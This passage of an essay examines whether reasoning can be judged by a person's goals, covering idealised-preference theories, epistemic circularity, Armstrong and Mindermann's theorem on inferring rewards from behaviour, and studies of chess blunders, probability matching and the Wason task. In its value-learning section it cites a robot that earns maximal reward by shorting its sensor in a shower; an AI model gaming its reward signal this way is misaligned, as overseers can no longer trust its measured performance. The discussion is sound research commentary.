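Unfortunately, a great many would pass, which is why Carlsmith calls self-ratification "too cheap." He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose Smith, an altruist, reads it. If he gives every argument its full weight, he becomes an egoist and is grateful that his open mind freed him from looking after other people. If he distrusts arguments for conclusions he finds repugnant, he remains an altruist and is grateful for his caution. Each way of reasoning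 serves the goals it leads to. Even brainwashing could pass. If someone brainwashes Smith into wanting nothing but paperclips, he may well believe the process showed him what really matters.

The definitional loop is therefore vicious as it stands, because too many answers fit, as they did with the lottery ticket. Further evidence could help with the ticket, because the man gets a certain amount of thrill from it whether or not anyone can measure it. But we can't learn from further facts about Smith what "reasoning well" should mean in the definition of his preferences, so somebody has to decide. Labinaz quotes Stich's remark that determining which goals matter for a given assessment is "fundamentally normative", and choosing how to idealise them seems to be the same kind of decision.

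### Information without good reasoning

One way to escape the circle is to take good reasoning out of the definition of people's goals and ask only what people would want if they had the relevant information. The goals would then not depend on any judgment about reasoning. But we would need a reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, and David Enoch has argued that those who think desires determine what is good for us have no such reason.

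Enoch's argument, as Sobel summarises it, compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its batteries because there is a correct time regardless of what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, no repair could make the reading more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should improve the desires before consulting them. Doing so suggests that there is a right answer independent of her desires, and that they are only a way of detecting it.

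Sobel replies with an analogy to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure that she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps ensure that she is responding to the ice cream rather than to the lingering taste of toothpaste, and they don't assume that there is a correct favourite apart from her own responses. In the same way, Sobel says, information gives people an accurate understanding of what each option would be like, so that their desires are about the options rather than a misconception.

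I find no flaw in the tasting example, but it doesn't justify everything in Railton's definition. It supports giving people accurate information, and accuracy is a matter of true belief. An evaluator who follows Sobel would use the truth-based standard to determine Smith's goals and the goal-based standard to judge the rest of his reasoning. This isn't circular, but Stich would presumably dislike it, since he argued that we have no special reason to value true beliefs.

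Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable", and the essay by crazy88 and a co-author sets out his objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many fully informed versions of her, and they may give conflicting advice. Some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgement of another. The ideal adviser would therefore have to live each life without remembering the others and then recover all the memories at once. Memories recovered this way might be a poor guide to what each life was like, and the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser who had known a much better existence might also decide that the ordinary person was better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after a severe brain injury.

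Connie Rosati's objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) concern the relation between the adviser and the person. In one example, a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, but if the woman has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have, and an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

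The defenders have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Norlin thinks Rosati never shows that the adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, so they don't apply to an account that requires only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that these accounts tie people to their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among the motives. gwern observes that Sobel's case assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes, and most of the objections lose their force if an adviser may sometimes be wrong.

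The critics have shown that "what Smith would want with full information" may not describe any one set of wants, but they have not shown that informed preferences are a hopeless idea. Removing good reasoning from the definition gets rid of the circle, but the definition may still fail to pick out one set of wants.

Carlsmith doubts that any refinement will remove the circle. The values someone ends up with may depend on the order in which they learn things. Having full information might take a brain the size of a galaxy, and someone with such a brain might want things that the original person could not understand. We could let people's present attitudes decide how to idealise them, but people are often torn about that too, and this would treat their views about the procedure as beyond error while leaving all their other values open to correction. If we let their idealised attitudes decide,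 the circle returns. We could set a limit, such as what ten copies of a person would want after thinking for a thousand years, but it is hard to justify that limit over a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point choose what to value, because there may be no answer to discover.

That is a more serious problem for a complete theory of value than for someone evaluating a doctor. Carlsmith allows that a person's idealised selves might agree about a good deal. He doubts, for example, that many of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible. An evaluator can rely on such agreement. It is hard to imagine a better informed version of the woman with the 10% threshold who would be glad that her doctor had given her the wrong figure. Where the idealised versions disagree, as they might about how much risk to accept for the sake of knowing, the evaluator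 cannot reach a verdict until someone chooses between them.

The essay by crazy88 and a co-author draws a related distinction between defining a person's good and estimating it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of estimation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. The essay makes this distinction while discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. The essay suggests simulating many versions of a person, who would vote and trade with one another as a kind of parliament. No version would have to live every life, so Sobel's worries about amnesia would not arise, and voting would settle conflicts between advisers. But somebody would still have to choose the voting rules,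 and Carlsmith points out that telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote using the best one doesn't help.

### Using reasoning to check reasoning

Someone who applies the goal-based standard has to estimate probabilities, compare outcomes and draw conclusions. When people evaluate themselves, they do this with the reasoning they are evaluating. This would be true even if they knew their goals perfectly and had no need to idealise them.

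The philosopher William Alston called the general problem epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it with the example of perception. To show that our senses are reliable, we might collect a sample of beliefs that came from them and count how many are true. But we can check those beliefs only by looking and listening again. We therefore rely on our senses being reliable when we accept the premises. Since no premise states that they are reliable, this differs from the ordinary mistake of using the conclusion as a premise. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this sort of procedure to asking a man whether he is honest.

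Alston held that such an argument can still succeed. If a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable source, and our senses are in fact reliable, then the premises are justified and so is the conclusion. But he worried that the same argument would work for a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, then we can show that they are by consulting them. The argument therefore does not help us tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which is what we wanted it to do.

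Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows what goes wrong. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She reads "full" on the gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is very accurate. Her procedure is worthless because she never checks the tank by other means, such as a dipstick, so she would reach the same conclusion even if the gauge were wrong.

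Most checks people make on their own reasoning are better than this. A doctor who believes that nearly all her patients who test positive are ill can look up their follow-up results, and in the screening programme she will find that nearly all of them were healthy. She has to use her own reasoning to read and count the results, but they can still show her that her habit is bad. Tversky and Kahneman had only human minds to study human judgement with, and they still found errors in it. Such checks add a second constraint that might conflict with the first, which Roxanne lacked.

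Such checks cannot answer someone who doubts all reasoning, because that person will doubt the checks too. Nor would it help to distrust every source of belief until we have shown that it is reliable. To show this we would need some true beliefs, and these would have to come from a source already shown to be reliable. We would soon run out of sources and have to reuse one. Philosophers have known this difficulty since antiquity as the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting circle as logical, and therefore worse than the epistemic circularity that the requirement to show reliability first was meant to avoid. It finds no completely satisfactory solution.

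W. V. Quine, who wanted psychology to play a part in the theory of knowledge, thought we should stop worrying about this circularity. As *Naturalized Epistemology* explains, he held that a scientific theory has consequences for experience only in combination with other theories. Since every theory already depends on the rest of science for support, he saw no reason not to use science to explain how science relates to observation. The article questions this inference, and there does seem to be a gap in it, because using chemistry to check a result in biology is different from using all of science to check all of science.

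Stich argued in 1988 that justification ends in the things people value, whereas many philosophers suppose it ends in our ordinary notion of rationality. This deals with the question of which standard to use in judging our standards, but the self-assessment loop remains because we still have to reason to find out what serves those values.

This loop is a weak objection to the goal-based standard because the alternatives share it. Anyone who prefers the truth-based standard must use their own reasoning to decide which beliefs are true, and anyone who prefers the rule-based standard must use it to decide whether a person has followed the rules. The loop is vicious if someone demands proof against every possible doubt, but none of the three standards could meet that demand. In ordinary cases, the loop is harmless as long as the reasoning being checked could have failed the check.

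## Can behaviour alone settle both the goals and the quality of the reasoning?

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who has all the information that watching a person could provide. She knows what each action leads to and knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never come up. She can therefore predict everything the person will do. Her only remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function, which contains the goals, and a planner, which contains the rationality and bias. But a great many splits fit any policy, and the policy provides no evidence for which one is right.

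### Any goals fit any behaviour

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π,

and each compatible pair is a decomposition of π. The observer can reject an incompatible pair, because it makes false predictions. Behaviour gives her no other test.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

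They rightly call the proof trivial. Its planner describes a person whose goals have no effect on what they do, but the proof still shows that behaviour can't rule out any goals. Behaviour also rules out few planners, since any planner that would produce π from some reward function remains possible.

A comment on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more realistic example. Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Perhaps he would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it, so we would help him by getting him to cut down. Or perhaps he is wrong to avoid heroin, because if he tried it, he would act like someone who wanted it. Most people would find the first explanation plausible and the second appalling, but both fit everything he does.

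Rival explanations can fit the same behaviour even when the planner is not strange. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been playing as if he has that hand, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet calling is a sensible way to pursue either.

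We could learn more by watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both games. Examining how she reaches her decision might also help, but Armstrong pointed out in a later talk that the parts of a mind don't come with labels. In a simple diagram of an agent, one can swap the knowledge and preferences boxes and the diagram still works.

### One purchase, three grades

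The man with the lottery ticket makes the simplest possible example. He is in one situation, standing in a shop with $2, and he has two actions, to buy the ticket or keep the money. His policy is to buy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate decompositions, so called because they can be built mechanically from any policy without learning anything about the person:

- An indifferent planner, which returns "buy" for every reward function, with a reward function that is zero for both actions.
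- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.

The third puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the second, and the two signs cancel. All three predict that he buys.

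To grade his reasoning by his goals, we can use regret, which is how much value he loses compared with the best he could have done:

regret = (best available reward) − (reward he gets).

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for keeping the $2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

(A footnote in the paper gives the third regret as −1, but by the paper's own definition it is +1.)

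He reasons perfectly by the second reward function. He also scores perfectly by the first, but only because no choice would have scored lower. He reasons as badly as anyone with those goals could by the third, because he took the worse of his two options. He bought the same ticket in all three cases, so the difference in grade comes entirely from the goals we attribute to him.

For this one purchase, the degenerate reward functions in the table match the two ordinary explanations. If we measure reward in dollars, the second reward function fits the man whose thrill leaves him a dollar better off, and the third fits the man who wants only money and loses a dollar on average. Only the planners are odd, because an anti-greedy planner with a love of money would leave a dollar on the pavement, whereas a man who wants money but misjudges lotteries would still pick it up.

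Dropping a dollar in front of the anti-greedy planner would not expose him. If he picks it up, the third decomposition still fits, because it assigns −1 to whatever he does. It now includes a dislike of finding money, and picking up the dollar counts as another failure to avoid what he dislikes. Over a lifetime, this decomposition gives him a regret of 1 at every step, while the second gives him none.

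### Why more observation does not help

Suppose an observer begins by thinking that one decomposition is three times as likely as another. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies this ratio by the observation's probability under the first decomposition divided by its probability under the second. If both decompositions produce the same policy, the multiplier is always 1, so the ratio is still three to one after a million observations.

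*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of how badly relying on behaviour alone can turn out. In the proof, two worlds produce exactly the same records of the man's behaviour, but the best thing to do for him is to buy him a ticket in one and to explain the odds in the other. A procedure that relies only on the records must buy the ticket with the same probability, q, in both worlds. It is therefore right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second. The smaller of these can't be more than one half, so in the worse of the two worlds the procedure does no better than a coin toss, however long the records are.

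Engineers who infer reward functions from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains another ambiguity, which comes from shaping and remains even when the observer knows the planner exactly. Shaping attaches bonuses and penalties to the states the agent passes through, and these cancel out over time whatever the agent does. All these reward functions make the same behaviour best in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so choosing the wrong one does little harm there. Theorem 1 is more serious because it allows reward functions that make opposite behaviours best.

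Watching the person do many different tasks does not settle the question either. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers the natural assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes some explanations, but someone who perfectly maximises one reward function still behaves, in every task, exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. A learner that inferred the negative and tried to maximise it would aim for the worst outcomes available. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proved a related result about telling biased users of AI systems from unbiased ones.

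### How much a value learner could lose

A value learner must act even if it can't tell which goals are right, so it might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well by all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how well this can work for a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, where water has short-circuited its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating human behaviour as a faulty signal of human goals.

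The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. Suppose the learner's own policy earns a total of V by R. It then earns −V by −R. Let M be the most that any policy could earn by R, and m the least. The best possible total by −R is then −m, so the learner's two regrets are

M − V by R, and V − m by −R.

These add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so one of them must be at least half of M − m, which is the largest regret any policy could have under R. If we choose the R that makes M − m largest, then for any policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

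For the lottery ticket, M − m is 1. Buying the man a ticket gives the learner a regret of 0 if he enjoys the thrill and 1 if he wants only money. Doing nothing reverses these values. If the learner tosses a coin to choose, its average regret is one half in both cases, and it can't guarantee a lower average.

The bound concerns the worst case, and a learner that guessed the right goals would have no regret. Everitt and colleagues found their own result unsurprising, since a robot can learn nothing about its true reward from a signal that could be wrong in any way. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that this part of the paper added little to the earlier theorem, and thought the important contribution was the paper's result about simplicity.

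### Does the simplest explanation help?

Theorems of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, show that a learner who assumes nothing about the problem can't expect to do better than guessing. The usual solution is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but we draw the smooth one, and it usually predicts the next point well. One might expect the same rule to identify a person's real goals.

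Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly need a much longer one.

Take any decomposition (p, R) of the man's policy, and suppose we have the shortest program for it. We need only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to get his policy. Another short instruction, "do this regardless of the goals", turns the policy into the indifferent planner, and a reward function of zero takes almost no code. So if K stands for complexity,

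K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c covers the few extra instructions. This holds for every decomposition, including the simplest one, so the first degenerate decomposition is always within c of being the simplest. Similar arguments apply to the other two.

Excluding three decompositions by name may be easy, although Armstrong expects others to turn up that are almost as degenerate. A second result is harder to avoid. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) is the same policy as p(R), and writing it down takes only two more minus signs. So even if the learner reached the true decomposition, with all the man's tastes and errors correctly described, there would be another of almost the same complexity in which he wants exactly the opposite.

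Other ways of measuring simplicity don't seem to solve the problem. A penalty on explanations that take a long time to run would count against the greedy planner, which has to check every action, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. (The greedy and anti-greedy planners would avoid the penalty too if planners had access to the reward function's code.) Requiring only the goals to be simple doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it is paired with the simplest possible goals. Requiring only the planner to be simple still allows the greedy planner, which is about as simple as planners get. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the goals should be about equally complex, but one could satisfy this by using one degenerate decomposition in some situations and another in the rest.

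### What they prove and what they conjecture

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then pick the true decomposition, but only because the designer already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as "apply p to R" and "put a minus sign in front" are short. The restriction seems fair, and ordinary programming languages meet it. But nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate c for any particular language. A reviewer of the submitted version, which used a somewhat different argument, thought the corresponding constant might be large enough to make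 the result unimpressive.

The size of c matters because a common way to turn complexity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the learner would assign the reversed goals about a thousandth of the probability of the true ones. But which version has the minus signs depends on the programming language. Some engineers write programs that maximise reward, and others write programs that minimise cost. In a language built for minimising cost, the true decomposition might need the extra signs. Such a convention would be an odd basis for deciding whether a man wants something or its opposite.

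None of this shows how complex the true decomposition is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proof, that any "reasonable" decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). If so, Occam's razor would strongly favour the degenerate ones. They doubt that anyone could define "reasonable" precisely without first solving most of the problem.

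They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, human bias is very detailed. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full decomposition would have to include the size of the effect for every product and every person. Second, judgments about bias seem to depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people have changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality and have failed.

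### Might Occam's razor be enough after all?

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these reasons support the wrong conclusion. They suggest that the true decomposition is complex, but they would need to show that it is more complex than the simplest program that produces human behaviour, which is complex too. The true decomposition might be that program. People do roughly what their goals and ways of thinking lead them to do, so describing those may be the shortest way to describe their behaviour. In that case, every degenerate decomposition would contain the true one. For example, writing down the indifferent planner requires the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would be p(R). A search that began with the shortest programs would then find the true decomposition first.

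Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because a similar one would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with initial conditions. One degenerate explanation starts with an empty universe and has a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly more complex than the simplest way of generating all those events, and physicists haven't finished finding the true laws either. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

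Armstrong replied that physicists can mostly do without the right split between laws and initial conditions, because they want to predict what happens. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. We could still use this theory to navigate a spacecraft. We couldn't use the reversed goals to help the man in the shop, although they predict his behaviour just as well. Kokotajlo answers that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, for which they do need the right split. He seems to be right, so the two cases differ less than Armstrong suggests. They still differ, because we don't build machines to pursue the initial conditions of the universe, as we might with human goals.

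Armstrong also offered a better argument for the conjecture. From the true decomposition we can calculate which of a person's habits are mistakes and how harmful each one is. Anchoring, for example, would count as a bias, but paying more for better-tasting chocolate would not. So the program for the true decomposition must be long enough to produce both the behaviour and this list of mistakes. The degenerate decompositions produce only trivial lists, in which everything is a mistake or nothing is. The true decomposition is therefore more complex than the degenerate ones, unless a short program can work out the list from the behaviour.

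The disagreement is therefore about whether such a program exists. Armstrong's evidence that it doesn't is that nobody has found one. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone has searched for explanations of human behaviour in order of program length. Armstrong accepts that this step has much weaker formal support than the earlier one. Kokotajlo has shown that the conjecture is still open. Even if it is false, the true decomposition would beat the degenerate ones by at most c, and its margin over the reversed one would still depend on the programming language.

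Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor isn't sufficient, though he mentions a case in which people appear to rely on it. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little and makes sure others see him give. We could explain this by real concern plus a series of special excuses, or by a wish to look concerned. The second explanation is simpler, and many of us would accept it. But both assume that the man acts more or less sensibly on what he wants. Simplicity helps us choose between his possible goals only because we have already ruled out planners such as the anti-greedy one, and we didn't learn to do that from his behaviour.

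His other doubt, which is more troubling for an evaluator, is that the simplest program for human behaviour may have many parts rather than dividing into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts count as goals. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue for something like this. According to this theory, people complete patterns learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of the norms they learn. The paper argues that this is simpler than rational-choice theory, which has to assume both a mechanism for maximising utility and a separate utility function for each context. If this is correct, preferring the simplest theory would lead us away from the split that the evaluator needs, and we might predict people very well without having any goals by which to grade them.

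### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines these as assumptions that distinguish between two decompositions of the same policy. Both decompositions predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour could show that such an assumption is true. Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's goals, rather than a method for discovering goals that already exist.

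His example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret, in the everyday sense rather than the numerical loss, reveal what they want. Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says "I'm happy" if she gets the sword and "I'm unhappy" if she gets the iPhone. Under the assumption, we can conclude that she prefers the sword. Without it, her words are only more behaviour to explain, and she might prefer the iPhone but like saying "I'm unhappy" when she has one.

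We still can't conclude that she is rational. She may want the sword, intend to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she always tells the truth. But if she could also act to affect which gift she gets, and she kept trying to get the sword, this explanation would require a complicated planner that is hopeless at lying but competent at everything else. Occam's razor would then count against it. Simplicity does help once another assumption has linked some of her behaviour to her goals.

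But expressions of regret are not always sincere. She will probably say she is delighted with the iPhone if a beloved but formal aunt has just handed it to her. The assumption therefore needs exceptions, and as they multiply, it becomes harder to tell a complicated rule about sincerity from a complicated set of goals. One reader of the post also imagined a disorder that makes people regret every choice, so that we could learn nothing from their regrets.

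People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Almost everyone who hears about the experiment with social security numbers considers the effect a bias, rather than evidence that people truly value chocolate more when their number ends in high digits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines. They infer that people who agree about such things must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

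The inference seems sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. Children learn a good deal about mistakes from other people, who tell them that gambling is foolish or that they will regret not wearing a coat. But to learn from these remarks, a child must already take them as information about what is good for people, so at least one assumption has to come before the lessons. That assumption could be very modest, and the child might use it to learn the rest from the surrounding culture. This would explain why people agree about anchoring yet differ, as the Americans and Indians did, about how to explain someone's actions.

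Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct. If everyone assumed that nobody could enjoy the days before a lottery draw, they would all agree that the man in the shop had made a mistake, and they might all be wrong. On Armstrong's stricter view, there would be nothing for them to be wrong about, because the assumption would help define what the man wants. This view is hard to accept here, since he either feels the thrill or doesn't. It is more plausible when people must decide whether a feeling, such as a craving for coffee, counts as one of their goals.

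Armstrong hopes that a value learner would need only a few assumptions of this kind. Psychologists have written a vast amount about which habits are biases, but a machine can't use that literature until it has some reason to treat their statements as evidence about people's goals. In his talk, he guessed that the first 2% of the work might be hard and the remaining 98% easy. His guess fits the example of the sword, where, given one assumption, simplicity could determine much of the rest.

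Recent work in machine learning has mostly accepted the theorem and looked for another source of information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples for which the designers already know the reward function. The behaviour can be irrational in any way, as long as the people whose goals the system later infers are irrational in the same way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough examples, the system's inferences become as good as the behaviour allows. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system also learns from the known reward functions, but someone must already have known what the people in the examples wanted.

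## Can the circle be broken by fixing the goals first?

An experimenter can try to avoid the circle by setting the goal herself. She gives people a task, decides in advance what counts as success, and grades what they do. If they share her goal, the only unknown is how well they reason, which she can infer from their behaviour. In the lottery example, this would be like knowing what the thrill is worth to the man before he walks into the shop.

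### Chess endgames

The method works best in chess, where the rules define winning. In positions with six or fewer pieces, we can also identify every mistake, because computers have solved them all by working backwards from finished games. The result is a tablebase, a database that lists whether each position is a win, loss or draw if both sides play perfectly.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to grade human chess moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Their data came from about 200 million online games between amateurs and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse. The resulting dataset had 24.6 million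 amateur decisions and 880,000 expert ones.

Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders, and a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

b / (c(n − b) + b).

The formula fits the data quite well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the experts. When half of the legal moves are blunders, it gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for experts. The formula closely resembles noisy rationality. Anderson and colleagues could measure how reliably people pursue the goal because they knew what it was. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to assume how reliably people pursue it.

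They also found errors that a model of random slips would miss. In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they give, the player to move had a forced win and even the worst moves led to a draw, so throwing away the win could not have been part of a longer plan. An observer without a tablebase who saw experts choose a move more often than beginners do would probably have concluded that it was a good move.

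The position mattered more than the player. Anderson and colleagues tried to predict blunders in a sample where half of the moves were blunders. Using only simple features of the position, such as the share of legal moves that were blunders, they were right 75% of the time. The two players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left on the clock 53%, and adding either to the features of the position didn't help. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than weak amateurs did when 30% were.

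The rules of chess define winning, but a player may not want to win. A father may be trying to lose to his daughter. A tournament leader who needs only a draw may sensibly give up a difficult win for an easy draw, a choice the tablebase counts as a blunder. The tablebase also assumes a perfect opponent. Anderson and colleagues point out that when two moves both keep a draw, one may be much more likely to lead a human opponent into a mistake, yet their definition treats the moves as equally good. Against a human, even a blunder can be the best move. Suppose a safe move keeps the draw, worth half a point, while a trap loses to one reply and wins against any other. If the opponent will miss that reply 80% of the time, the trap is worth 0.8 points on average.

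Most positions have more than six pieces. For these, researchers have to rely on chess engines, which play far better than people but can't guarantee that a move is best. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared players' moves with those of an engine of similar strength and found that departing from the engine's choice could lead to better results. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that positions engines rate as equal consistently produce lopsided results between humans. So even in chess, a move's grade can depend on whether the goal is to play soundly or to beat a particular opponent.

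### Guessing the next light

Suppose a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green one 30%, in random order, and a person has to guess each time which will be next. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70% of the trials and green on the rest, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right when they guess red and red comes up, or guess green and green comes up:

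0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If the goal is to guess correctly, matching costs 12 correct answers in every hundred.

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, discuss the more favourable explanation that people match because they are looking for a pattern. Someone who suspects that green follows two reds has to guess green now and then to find out. In earlier studies, people who did a verbal task at the same time matched less, presumably because they were too busy to look for patterns. As a result, they scored better than people who could give the lights their full attention.

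Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how likely a pattern is and how long the game will last. Suppose searching takes 100 guesses and loses 12 correct answers, while finding a pattern that predicts every light gains 30 correct answers per hundred guesses afterwards. If 1,000 guesses remain after the search, searching raises the expected score only if the chance of finding such a pattern is above 12/300, or 4%. If only 100 remain, the chance must be above 40%. A person who matches may therefore share the experimenter's goal but overestimate the chance of a pattern. Or they may care less about their score than about finding out how the lights work. The score doesn't show whether they have a mistaken belief or a different goal, just as the purchase of the lottery ticket didn't.

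*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009) reports experiments designed to exclude the favourable explanation. People kept matching for money even when they had no way to find or exploit a pattern, and many of them rated always guessing the common outcome as the better strategy once it was described to them. The ratings are stronger evidence than the guesses because these people were judging their own strategy by whatever goal they had. But not everyone gave that rating. Koehler and James, in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, also allow for smart and dumb versions of both strategies. Someone who always guesses the common outcome may have searched for a pattern and given up, or may never have thought about it.

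### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that psychologists have disagreed about ever since. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You must decide which cards you need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule, so the standard answer is the A and the 7. *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (Elqayam and Evans, 2011) reports that about one person in ten gives this answer. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

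Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, reply that psychologists were grading people by an outdated philosophy of science, in which the way to test a theory is to try to refute it. They suggest that people choose the cards that will tell them most. The person is unsure whether the rule holds or whether the letters and numbers are unrelated. If p is the probability that the rule holds, we can measure the uncertainty in bits:

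H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the person is certain. The expected information from a card is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after seeing the other side.

Suppose that one card in ten has an A, one in five has a 3, and the chances are even to begin with. If the rule holds, every A has a 3 on its back, so half of the 3s must have an A. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth of them do. Finding an A behind the 3 therefore raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 83%, while finding another letter lowers it to 36%. On average, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.85. The same calculation for each card gives:

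| Card | Could it break the rule? | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.61 |
| 3 | No | 0.15 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.05 |
| G | No | 0.01 |

The 7 could refute the rule but probably won't, because even if the rule is false, only one 7 in ten has an A on its back. The A and the 3, the popular choice, are therefore the most informative pair. This depends on As and 3s being rare. If half the cards had an A and 60% had a 3, the 7 would be worth 0.31 bits and the 3 only 0.09.

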